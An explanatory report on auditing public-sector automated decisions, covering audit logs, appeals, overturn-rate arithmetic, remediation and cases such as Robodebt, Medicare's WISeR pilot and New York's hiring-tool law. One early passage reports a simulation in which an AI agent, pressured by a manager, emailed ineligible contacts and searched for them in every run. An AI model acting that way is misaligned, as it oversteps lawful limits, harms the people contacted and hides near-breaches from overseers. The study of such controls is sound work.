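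The agency can also test the log by staging an event. A tester submits a fictitious claim with two files, one of them unreadable. A caseworker who knows about the test opens the files for 90 seconds, refuses the claim and changes the stated reason the next day. A colleague who hasn't seen the script then uses only the log to work out what happened. If the colleague reports that the caseworker saw both files, the log is recording what the system sent to the screen, not what the screen displayed. The agency should remove the fictitious claim after the test, and repeat the test after any update to the model or the claims software.

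### What a log changes

A log doesn't stop anything by itself. Voroshilov tested an AI agent at a simulated Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contacts, of whom 14 could lawfully receive a quarterly update by email. A manager then sent six messages complaining that the number of recipients was too low. When the agent's instructions stated who was eligible, it emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When they didn't, it did so in 13 of 15. (The abstract's lower figure of 2 in 15 comes from runs with only three messages.)

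Voroshilov then added four controls to the runs with the vague instructions: a stated purpose, limits on the search tool, a check before each email, and a log that compared the agent's authorised reach with its actual reach at every step. With all four, the agent emailed no ineligible people in 15 runs. Voroshilov reports that the log had no effect on any outcome. This is plausible, since the log neither blocked nor instructed the agent. But the experiment didn't test the claim, because every run with some controls removed still had the log, and no run had the log alone.

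The log did change what the firm could find out. Under pressure, the agent searched for ineligible people in every run, even when its instructions were clear and it emailed none of them. A compliance officer who read every email it sent would have found nothing wrong. Only the logged searches showed how close the agent had come to a breach. This is one simulated firm and one task, and Voroshilov has a commercial interest in AI governance advice, but a review of the emails would miss these searches whatever their exact rate. Similarly, the benefits agency could read every refusal letter without learning that investigators had been looking up claimants' scores.

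Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras are one example. Police departments across the US can search one another's cameras, and each search leaves a log entry with the agency, the time and a reason that the officer types. In May 2025, *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, published by the news site 404 Media, counted more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". The count came from a search log that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request. Illinois law bars police from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. The Illinois Secretary of State's office then audited the data sharing, and announced in August 2025 that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access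 to Illinois cameras.

The searches were discovered only because some officers were candid about their reasons. Others typed "investigation" or something as vague, and nobody can tell from the log whether those searches were lawful. The count could also be too high, since a search for a federal agency may concern an ordinary crime. Rejecting searches that contain words such as "immigration" would probably teach officers to write "investigation" instead. A compulsory case number would be better, because an auditor can open the case file and check that it matches the search. The benefits agency has the same weakness if its caseworkers can type "see file". It could require them to name the document that supports each refusal, so that an auditor can read it.

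### Privacy and cost

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a claim contains a household's income, rent and perhaps medical circumstances. It also records how long each caseworker spends on each file, which managers may be tempted to turn into a target. These are good reasons to limit what the log records, but most of the risk depends on who can read it and for how long.

The simplest answer is to limit access. Auditors and appeal staff could open the entries for a named claim, managers could see only totals, and the system would record every time someone reads the log. VDE's summary of the draft standard describes a similar rule for outsiders, who would need permission and would have to guarantee that they can store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

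Retention periods are harder to combine with a hash chain because deleting an entry breaks the chain. The agency can avoid this by storing personal details separately and putting only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete a bank statement on schedule and still prove that the log is otherwise unchanged. Brömme likewise recommends sending outside anchors only fingerprints, never the documents. A fingerprint of a short entry can still leak information. If an entry contains only a claim number and "paid" or "refused", an outsider who knows the number can calculate both possible fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint prevents this.

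Storage costs depend mostly on whether the log copies documents. If each claim produces 20 entries of one kilobyte, 10,000 claims a week add up to about 10 gigabytes a year. If each claim also has five megabytes of papers, copying them into the log would add 2.6 terabytes a year, so the log should refer to the stored papers instead. For the AI agents that Dai and colleagues studied, the second record needed at least 1.08 times the space of the record it checked, and took 2.78 times the space the way they stored it. Staff time to read and test the log will usually cost the agency more than storage.

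Selective logging reduces both problems. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events, such as human approvals and data transfers, individually, and routine ones in periodic batches. But the agency has to choose what to log before it knows what will go wrong, and ISO/IEC's draft says developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. A reasonable compromise for the benefits model is to keep all six kinds of entry for every flagged claim and for a random 5% of the 9,000 claims that the model clears each week. For the rest, the agency could keep only the input's fingerprint, the version, the score and the payment. If a new kind of fault appears among the cleared claims, the agency would have about 450 full records from each week to study.

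## Handling appeals and measuring what was put right

A good audit log helps the tenant whose tenancy agreement never opened on the caseworker's screen only if she can make someone look at the log. OMB requires US agencies to offer appeals where appropriate but leaves most of the design to them. An appeal that can change her outcome has six parts.

| Part | What the tenant should get | How it can fail |
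|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter explaining that a model flagged her claim and a caseworker refused it | The letter omits the model, so she doesn't know to question its data |
| Reasons | "We have no proof of your tenancy. You sent two files, and the caseworker saw one." | "Your claim does not meet the criteria" gives her nothing to contest |
| Deadlines | Three months to appeal, and an answer within 14 days | Nothing happens when the agency misses its own deadline |
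| Reviewer | Someone new to the case who opens both files and can order payment | The reviewer has ten minutes, or can only recommend a payment |
| Money meanwhile | Provisional payments until the decision | She loses the flat before she wins the appeal |
| Correction | Back payment, and removal of the flag and refusal from her file | Her next claim shows a "previous refusal" and a caseworker treats it as a warning |

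The reasons have to be facts she can dispute. If the reason is "no proof of tenancy", she can send the agreement again, but a score of 0.82 gives her nothing specific to answer.

The agency can calculate whether its reviewers have enough time. If 40 appeals arrive each week and a proper review takes two hours, it needs 80 hours of work a week, or a little over two full-time reviewers. With only one, the queue grows by about 22 appeals a week, and the agency soon can't meet the 14-day limit.

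Provisional payments are the part an agency is most likely to resist, because it may not get the money back from people who lose. But withholding payment harms the people who win. Suppose 100 people appeal, each appeal takes six weeks, and 80 succeed. Paying everyone in the meantime gives the 20 who lose a total of 120 weeks of benefit they weren't entitled to, while paying no one deprives the 80 who win of a total of 480 weeks of benefit while they wait.

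### What went wrong in Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, has tested AI in a similar role since January 2026. Under its pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), doctors in six states can request advance approval of payment for certain procedures, such as epidural steroid injections. Six technology companies, one per state, use AI to review the requests, and a clinician must confirm every refusal. If a doctor doesn't request approval, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

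The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) in March 2026 for records of the pilot. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more pages on 27 October. According to EFF's index, these include requests for information or corrective action plans that CMS sent to four of the six companies. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters, which date from the pilot's first three months.

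| Company and state | Date of letter | What CMS had found |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, against a limit of three |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | The online portal still wasn't working after an extended deadline |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
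| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" |

A patient can't contest a decision that never arrives or a letter that is blank, so these failures blocked appeals at the first two parts, notice and reasons, before any reviewer could see them.

The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected the clinical reviews. CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. Virtix also had to submit a plan, according to EFF's account of an earlier batch of records. The letters are good evidence that CMS noticed problems within weeks, but as Hanson points out, they don't establish that patients lost necessary care. The earlier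 batch does include complaints from Ohio doctors about patients in severe pain who waited weeks for an answer.

The written rules for refusals are fairly generous. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires refusal letters to explain the decision in detail. It also lets doctors resubmit a request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. But doctors reported waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone in connection with these discussions, according to a June 2026 letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

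Formal appeal rights begin only after the doctor has provided the refused treatment, billed Medicare, and had the claim denied. If the doctor won't take that financial risk, the patient has no formal appeal, and the request can only be resubmitted.

In Arizona, doctors had claims denied even after getting approval, because Medicare requires a tracking number that often arrived days later, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. This is a failure of correction, since the right decision was in one system but not in the one that paid claims.

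The companies also have a financial interest in refusals. CMS sets their payment at 25% of what Medicare typically spends on a refused service, before adjustments. For a treatment that usually costs Medicare $4,000, the company could earn up to $1,000. It earns nothing if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, which discourages refusals that doctors will probably challenge but not wrong refusals that go unchallenged. CMS also adjusts payments for quality, but EFF found that low scores cut them by only 5% to 10%, which would still leave at least $900 of the $1,000.

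### The rise from 62% to 84% in Texas

The pilot's most widely quoted figures are for Texas and come from Washington Post reporting in March 2026, not from the released records. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% after human review. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) cites these figures as evidence of unusually frequent denials. According to PYMNTS, the reviewers were physicians at Cohere Health, the company that runs the pilot in Texas, so the review was internal and not an independent appeal.

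If both percentages are shares of all requests, as the published accounts suggest, then 620 of every 1,000 requests were approved at first. Physicians approved another 220 of the remaining 380, or 58%, and 160 remained unapproved. This is strong evidence that the human review mattered. It is weaker evidence that the AI was wrong 220 times, because we should expect physicians to approve many of the uncertain cases a system sends them. Some requests may also have been approved only because the requesting doctor supplied a missing document. The figures don't show how many of the last 160 requests should have been approved.

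Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* dates the pilot's effective start to 15 January, so the figures also cover only about two months. It warns that one state may not represent the whole pilot. EFF compares the Texas results with an approval rate above 92% in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. A lower rate is unsurprising in WISeR, which covers only services that CMS considers prone to waste. Prior authorization elsewhere in traditional Medicare is a closer comparison because it also applies to a short list of services. CMS approved about 77% of those requests in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with 84% in Texas.

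### The limits of an overturn rate

Suppose the benefits agency refused 10,000 claims, 1,000 of the claimants appealed, and 800 of them won. The overturn rate is 80% if the agency divides by appeals, but 8% if it divides by refusals. Critics will quote the first figure and the agency will quote the second, but neither figure measures the share of refusals that were wrong.

That share depends on the 9,000 people who didn't appeal. Let $a$ be the share of refusals that claimants appealed, $v$ the share of appeals that succeeded, and $u$ the unknown share of wrong decisions among the other refusals. If the appeal decisions were correct, the overall share of wrong refusals is:

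$$w = a v + (1-a)u = 0.08 + 0.9u$$

The appeals data show only that between 8% and 98% of refusals were wrong. The figure is 8% if all 9,000 unchallenged refusals were right ($u = 0$) and 98% if they were all wrong ($u = 1$).

Some people probably don't appeal because they know they would lose. Others don't appeal because they are ill, can't read the letter, or have already moved in with relatives, and these reasons have nothing to do with the strength of their claims. So $u$ could be far below 80% or, for some groups, above it.

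The agency can estimate $u$ by rechecking a random sample of the unappealed refusals, as it does with the flags that caseworkers uphold. Suppose reviewers find that 15% of the sampled refusals were wrong. The intervals below use the Wilson formula for the sample and then add the 800 successful appeals.

| Unappealed refusals reviewed | Wrong | Share of all 10,000 refusals that were wrong, 95% interval |
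|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8% to 98% (no estimate possible) |
| 20 | 3 | 12.7% to 40.4% |
| 100 | 15 | 16.4% to 29.0% |
| 300 | 45 | 18.3% to 25.5% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 19.6% to 23.6% |

Reviewing even 20 files removes most of the uncertainty. With 300, the best estimate is that 2,150 refusals were wrong, of which appeals corrected 800. The agency therefore still owes money to about 1,350 people, and the head of claims needs to see this number most. One caseworker reviewing 100 claims a week can finish the 300 files in three weeks.

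The reviewers shouldn't know the original decision. If they see only the original file, they will miss people who were eligible but didn't know which document to send. People who appeal can send new evidence, so the agency should contact everyone in the sample and let them do the same. It should report those who don't reply separately, because counting them as correctly refused would lower the estimate of wrongful refusals without any evidence.

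An overturn rate also makes a poor target. If the agency simplified its appeal form and 2,000 people appealed, of whom 1,300 won, the rate would fall from 80% to 65% although 500 more households got their money. A manager with a target for the rate could make appeals harder or approve the most embarrassing cases before they count. For each successful appeal, it is more useful to record whether the caseworker misjudged the evidence, never saw it though it was on file, or didn't have it. The tenant's case belongs in the second group, which points to a fault in the software.

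### Appeal figures for Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage closely resembles the worked example, but on a national scale. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures cover all requests, whether or not an insurer used AI.

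The table below compares them with older figures for traditional Medicare and with two 2025 plans from one insurer, Select Health. The plan figures cover non-urgent requests and come from the insurer's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* and *2025 MEDICAID CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*. Medicaid is the public programme for people with low incomes. The last two columns use the formula above.

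| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of denials | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 9% to 98% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 2% to 95% |
| Select Health Medicare plan, 2025 | 6.2% | 97% | 6.0% | 6% to 99.8% |
| Select Health Medicaid plan, 2025 | 56% | 45% | 25% | 25% to 69% |

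Appeals reversed a quarter of the denials by Select Health's Medicaid plan but only 6% of those by its Medicare plan. The Medicare plan still looks much worse if judged only by its overturn rate, because it lost 147 of 152 appeals. The Medicaid figures are more informative because more than half of that plan's denials were appealed, leaving a smaller share unexamined.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a required document. The patient faces the same delay either way, but the remedy for missing documents is a clearer form rather than better reviewers.

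The latest figures are for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that insurers in three markets denied at least one in eight standard requests. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* gives the denial rate for Medicare Advantage as 12%, and MedCity News (2026) reports that about 67% of appealed denials there were overturned. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 series, which uses all the decisions that insurers reported to CMS, because the newer analysis uses standard requests in the figures that insurers published themselves. The change from 7.7% to 12% therefore doesn't show that denials rose, and the appeal figures don't show that appeals became less successful. Denial rates also varied widely between companies, from 2% to 25%, according to *Prior authorization denials vary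 widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026).

In their letter about WISeR, members of Congress ask CMS for the appeal rate, the overturn rate and the share of refused requests that Medicare eventually pays for. The share eventually paid is the most useful measure because it would also count refusals that doctors reversed by resubmitting. But only a random review could show how many patients gave up on treatment they were entitled to.

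### Finding everyone a fault has harmed

When the tenant wins her appeal, the agency pays her and could close the case. But the file viewer that failed on her agreement has probably failed on other people's. Remediation means repairing the fault and its effects for all of them, including those who never complained. For this fault, the agency would:

1. Describe the fault precisely enough to search for it: a claimant uploaded a file, the viewer couldn't open it, and a caseworker refused the claim.
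2. Search the audit log for every such claim, including those from people who withdrew or have since died.
3. Decide each claim again with the missing file open.
4. Pay what it owes automatically, with interest and any late fees the claimant had to pay.
5. Repair the viewer, and stop caseworkers from refusing a claim while any file is unread.
6. Test the repair with unreadable files, then repeat the search every month.

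The fourth step matters because many agencies would find it cheaper to invite people by letter to apply. People who didn't appeal the first letter are unlikely to answer a second one, so inviting applications would mostly help those who needed it least. If the agency already has a claimant's bank details, it can pay first and explain afterwards.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the search finds 340 of the 10,000 refusals. To check for omissions, staff draw 100 of the other 9,660 and find no unread files. By the same calculation as for a run of successful drills, up to about 3% of the 9,660 could still have the fault, or roughly 285 people, nearly as many as the search found. If staff checked 300 instead and still found no unread files, the possible number would fall to about 96.

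The effects of a faulty model are harder to trace than those of a faulty viewer. If version 4.3 wrongly flags tenants with joint leases, the logs don't record that those flags are wrong. The agency has to run the affected claims through the repaired version and see which results change. A claim whose result stays the same may still need attention, because a caseworker could have refused it for a reason the flag suggested.

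### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a completed case in which the government did most of this, but years late. From 2015, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with annual income figures from the tax office, and demanded repayment when the two appeared to conflict. The scheme used a fixed rule rather than machine learning. It divided annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

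The rule fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Annual earnings were A$26,000, so the rule assigned A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The government concluded that this person had concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

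Individual appeals worked for some people. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge the ruling in a higher forum or apply it to other recipients, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. So the same formula continued to produce new debts even after people appealed successfully.

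In November 2019 the government stopped relying solely on averaging and conceded in the Federal Court that one debt based on it was unlawful. In May 2020 it announced refunds for about 470,000 debts. By the time the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the government had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had repaid about A$751 million. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

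Using one fixed formula made the victims comparatively easy to find, because staff could search for every debt that relied on averaging. Victims were also easier to find in Michigan, where the MiDAS system used fixed rules to accuse unemployment claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 of its fully automated accusations and found 93% of them wrong. The review included people who had never appealed, so it caught errors that an overturn rate would miss.

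The Australian refunds didn't make up for the years people had spent without the money, and a royal commission in 2023 heard from families who connected relatives' suicides with the debts. An agency can't remedy that kind of harm afterwards, which is the best reason to treat the first few successful appeals as a possible sign of a wider fault.

### Outcome measures for remediation

For the viewer fault, suppose that 210 of the 340 refused claimants turn out to have been eligible and the agency manages to pay 190 of them. It could report the results like this:

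| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for the viewer fault |
|---|---|---|
| Time to remedy | From the day the claimant should have had the money to the day it arrives | Half paid within 11 weeks, nine in ten within 19 |
| Share of affected people reached | People paid, divided by everyone the agency owes | 190 of 210, or 90% |
| Recurrence | New cases of the fault after the repair, divided by the occasions when it could have happened | 0 of 30 unreadable files |
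| Appeals followed up | Successful appeals that led to a search for others, divided by all successful appeals that revealed a fault | 1 of 3 |

Each of these can look better than it should. If the agency measures time only for people it has paid, abandoning the 20 it can't find improves the result. It should count them as still waiting, so the table reports times as shares of all 210 people. The agency also has to measure time from the harm, not the complaint. Robodebt's refunds began about two months after the announcement, but about five years after the earliest debts.

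The share reached depends on how complete the search was. If staff checked 300 refusals outside the list and found no errors, the fault could still have affected up to 96 more claimants. If the same proportion of them were eligible as in the first group, the agency would owe another 59 people, and the share reached would fall from 90% to about 71%. The record should give both figures until a larger check rules out the lower one.

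A recurrence rate of zero means little after only 30 files, for the same reason a short run of successful drills does. The measure "appeals followed up" would have exposed Robodebt earliest. In 2017 the government could have counted the tribunal rulings against averaging and checked how many had led it to look for other people with the same kind of debt.

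## Auditing a complete record

The benefits agency now has a delivery record with all seven parts, the results of some drills, a log and several months of appeals. An auditor has to find out how much of the record is true.

### The auditor's procedure

1. Turn each sentence into a claim that could be false. "Staff regularly review the model's flags" might become "Every week, caseworkers decide 200 randomly chosen claims again without seeing the flags." If nobody at the agency will agree to a precise version, the auditor notes that the sentence can't be tested.
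2. Write down what evidence would refute the claim before looking at any. Here it could be a week with only 90 rechecked claims, or a screen that showed the flag during the recheck.
3. Draw the sample without the author's help, from a source the author doesn't control.
4. Test the claim against criteria fixed in advance. If the answer takes judgement, two people decide separately and compare.
5. Grade the claim as stated, in place, tested or shown by outcomes, and add the date and the model version. A claim that fails its test gets "failed", however well it did on earlier checks.
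6. Give every defect an owner, a deadline and a retest, and look for the same defect elsewhere.

The third step is the easiest to skip, because the author knows where everything is and will usually offer to help. For example, a rule may require a second caseworker to check every refusal of a claimant who needs an interpreter. The author produces 20 files, all with two signatures. The auditor draws 40 such refusals from the post room's copies of letters and finds nine with only one signature, all from Saturdays, when only one caseworker is on shift. The author needn't have hidden anything, since the 20 files could have come from a folder that the weekday team keeps.

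*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from aviation certification, would move the second step earlier. Whoever writes a governance document would specify in it what evidence will demonstrate compliance and why that evidence is sufficient. The paper also recommends aviation's default of assuming that a system is invalid until someone demonstrates otherwise. Morgan adds a schedule of checks and an owner for each control, and grades the evidence as supporting a control fully, partially or not at all. The "partially" grade suits the interpreter rule because it holds only from Monday to Friday.

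A twelve-page record might contain 60 testable claims. If 40 of them can be tested by checking a setting or a file, at 15 minutes each, and the other 20 need a sample or a drill, at four hours each, the audit takes about 90 hours.

### The benefits record, graded

The table shows one important claim from each part of the agency's record.

| Part | Claim | What the auditor found | Grade | Next test |
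|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Version 4.2 scores online claims only, with a cut-off of 0.70 | The live settings match, and none of 200 scored claims began on paper | In place | Change the cut-off on a copy and see whether the nightly comparison raises an alarm |
| Prohibited uses | No one can refuse a flagged claim without opening the papers and recording a reason | The refuse button stayed inactive in 20 attempts to get round the limit | Tested | Search managers' reports for counts of released flags, which no software limit prevents |
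| Errors by group | Wrong refusals are 8% with and without an interpreter | The counts are right, but group B has only 50 cases | Tested, inconclusive | Recheck 250 more group B cases from the archive |
| Fallbacks | Two departments will lend 20 caseworkers within five working days | Neither department will | Failed | Bring in five borrowed caseworkers for a day |
| Appeals | "Tuesday team deals, see folder" | Reviewers answered 57 of 60 appeals within 14 days and paid everyone who won | Shown by outcomes | Handle a week of appeals without the two most experienced reviewers |
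| Stop conditions | The duty manager can end payment holds within two hours | 35 minutes in the second drill, which the agency had announced | Tested | Hold an unannounced drill with the deputy on duty |
| Retirement plan | The supplier will provide a working copy of any old version for appeals | The promise is in the contract, but nobody has used it | Stated | Ask for version 4.1 and rerun one old claim |

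The fallback plan is the best-written part of the record, with four pages that include priority rules, a diagram and the signature of the head of claims. It also names the departments, the number of staff and the deadline, so the auditor can test it with two phone calls. The auditor learns that one department merged into another last year, and its successor has no spare caseworkers. The second department's manager has never heard of the plan. With 30 caseworkers instead of 50, the agency can tolerate an outage of at most 30 days, not the 42 that the head of claims has been relying on.

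The appeals entry is the most poorly documented in the record, but in the 60 appeals that the auditor drew at random, the reviewers had opened every file. When software had caused a wrong refusal, they had also searched for other claimants affected by the same fault and paid them. However, this routine depends on two people, one of whom retires in March, and claimants can't hold the agency to a deadline it never wrote down. Someone should spend an afternoon recording what the team does. The risk is that a manager will instead describe what the team ought to do, replacing a short, accurate entry with a longer one that is wrong.

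*Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a similar case in a system of cooperating AI agents. A draft claimed that the system tracked where its material came from. A checking agent called the Corroborator rejected the claim because the documentation didn't describe how the tracking worked. The feature did work, and improving the documentation resolved the objection. The rejection was still reasonable, since a checker that has only the documents can't distinguish an undocumented feature from an invented one. The benefits auditor, unlike the Corroborator, can also watch the Tuesday team at work.

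Averaging the seven grades would be a mistake. A good appeals process doesn't compensate for a missing fallback, and an average would encourage the agency to raise its score by improving the easy parts.

### One violation or seventeen

Two sets of reviewers in New York City checked the same 32 companies and reached very different results. The companies used software to help choose whom to hire or promote, a practice Local Law 144 has regulated since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. An independent auditor compares the tool's results for people of different sexes and races, but the law sets no pass mark.

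The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement in December 2025, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt write that these cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells such bias audits.

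Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, and several could belong to one company, so they don't show that half of the 32 companies broke the law. But employers in general probably comply less often than those in the sample, because the department took the companies from lists of those that had already published a bias audit. This left out any employer that should have published one and didn't.

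The department had a formal Enforcement Workbook and had arranged for technical help from the city's technology office. DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when deciding whether companies had complied. Its reviewers therefore worked without the fixed criteria in the fourth step of the auditor's procedure, which probably explains much of the gap.

Otherwise the department relied mainly on complaints. Commissioner Mayuga told the city council that it hadn't received a significant number of them (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the hotline worked perfectly, few applicants would know that software had screened them out, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

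Mayuga also testified that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. That is a fair defence of a slow start, but a weaker one for not using the workbook. In its reply to the audit, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It maintained that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but declined to take the steps most likely to produce such evidence: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations without complaints, and investigating all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

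The Comptroller's 2026 follow-up report concerns a different audit, which examined city agencies' own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partially implemented recommendations from 2023 and still relied on agencies to report their own tools. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement of the hiring law as depending on whether the department acted on the hiring-law audit. The department now has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities.

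### What employers and their auditors published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies can use the same software and have different duties.

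Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or outside its scope. They also wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. But Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law does allow proactive enforcement, though the department rarely uses it.

Organizations can also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The law sets fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one.

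*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, covers all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024, from 44 reports. Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores are the same for every group on average, so that audit contained no information about how the tool treats people.

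Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. US regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selects $s$, and another $x$ applicants might belong to it, the group's true selection rate $r$ lies between these limits:

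$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le r \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of them were selected, and the impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. On this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. On the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure is 28%. Both figures are good reasons not to call an audit "passed", but they don't show that the tools discriminate. One auditor used "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this firm reported a "failed" result.

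Some reports also had the same results as another employer's report, or repeated results within the same report. All of these duplicates were in audits by DCI Consulting. The law lets employers pool their data, so duplicates can be legitimate, but a reader can't tell how much of a company's audit concerns that company. Some employers overwrote their old report by posting the new one at the same web address. The benefits agency should keep every dated version of its record, because an auditor needs last year's figures to check whether a defect persisted.

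Even a careful bias audit covers only the tool. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process at Barcelona's public employment agency, from vacancy to shortlist, using about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Overall, women and men did about equally well. But for mid-salary jobs, women reached the shortlist at 79% of men's rate, and candidates aged 55 and over were absent, although they made up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

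Agency staff chose search terms and picked candidates without recording why, and the vendor withheld details of how the platform matched and ranked people. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, so it can't show how much of the gap was unfair or which step caused it. An auditor who tested only the platform would have missed the staff's part in the result.

### Why documents and practice drift apart

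A record can become untrue without anyone lying, because the author's job usually ends when the record is complete. At the benefits agency, the project manager gets credit for having a signed file on launch day, but none for running a drill that finds a fault and delays the launch. The person who wrote the fallback plan needed two departments to lend staff, and typed their names in a minute when getting their agreement might have taken a month.

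The sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines plans for cleaning up huge oil spills and evacuating people after a nuclear accident. The organisations had little experience of these events and little ability to do what they had promised, but the plans reassured the public and regulators that the danger was under control. The benefits agency's fallback is less fanciful, because offices do borrow staff from one another, and the agency can turn it into a real plan by making the calls.

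Systems also keep changing after someone signs the record. If two changes a month affect the benefits record, and staff correctly update it for 95% of them, the record has a 71% chance of containing at least one error after a year. If staff update it for only 80%, about five of the year's 24 changes will be missing. Claimants' circumstances can change too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may handle long COVID claims badly.

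*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists six ways governance records decay, including stale content, shrinking coverage and accumulating overrides. The list draws on research into accidents, including Diane Vaughan's work on how organisations come to accept departures from their own rules as normal. At the benefits agency, an engineer might lift the limit on refusals for one afternoon because the document store is down. If nothing bad happens, the next exception might last a week. After a year, caseworkers may think the limit applies only on quiet days.

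An audit should catch this, but auditors have their own reasons to prefer checking documents. They can check training certificates for 30 caseworkers in ten minutes and have a tidy file, whereas finding out whether those caseworkers catch wrong flags takes days and may start an argument. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked organisations' systems of control instead of the work itself, and organisations changed to become easier to audit.

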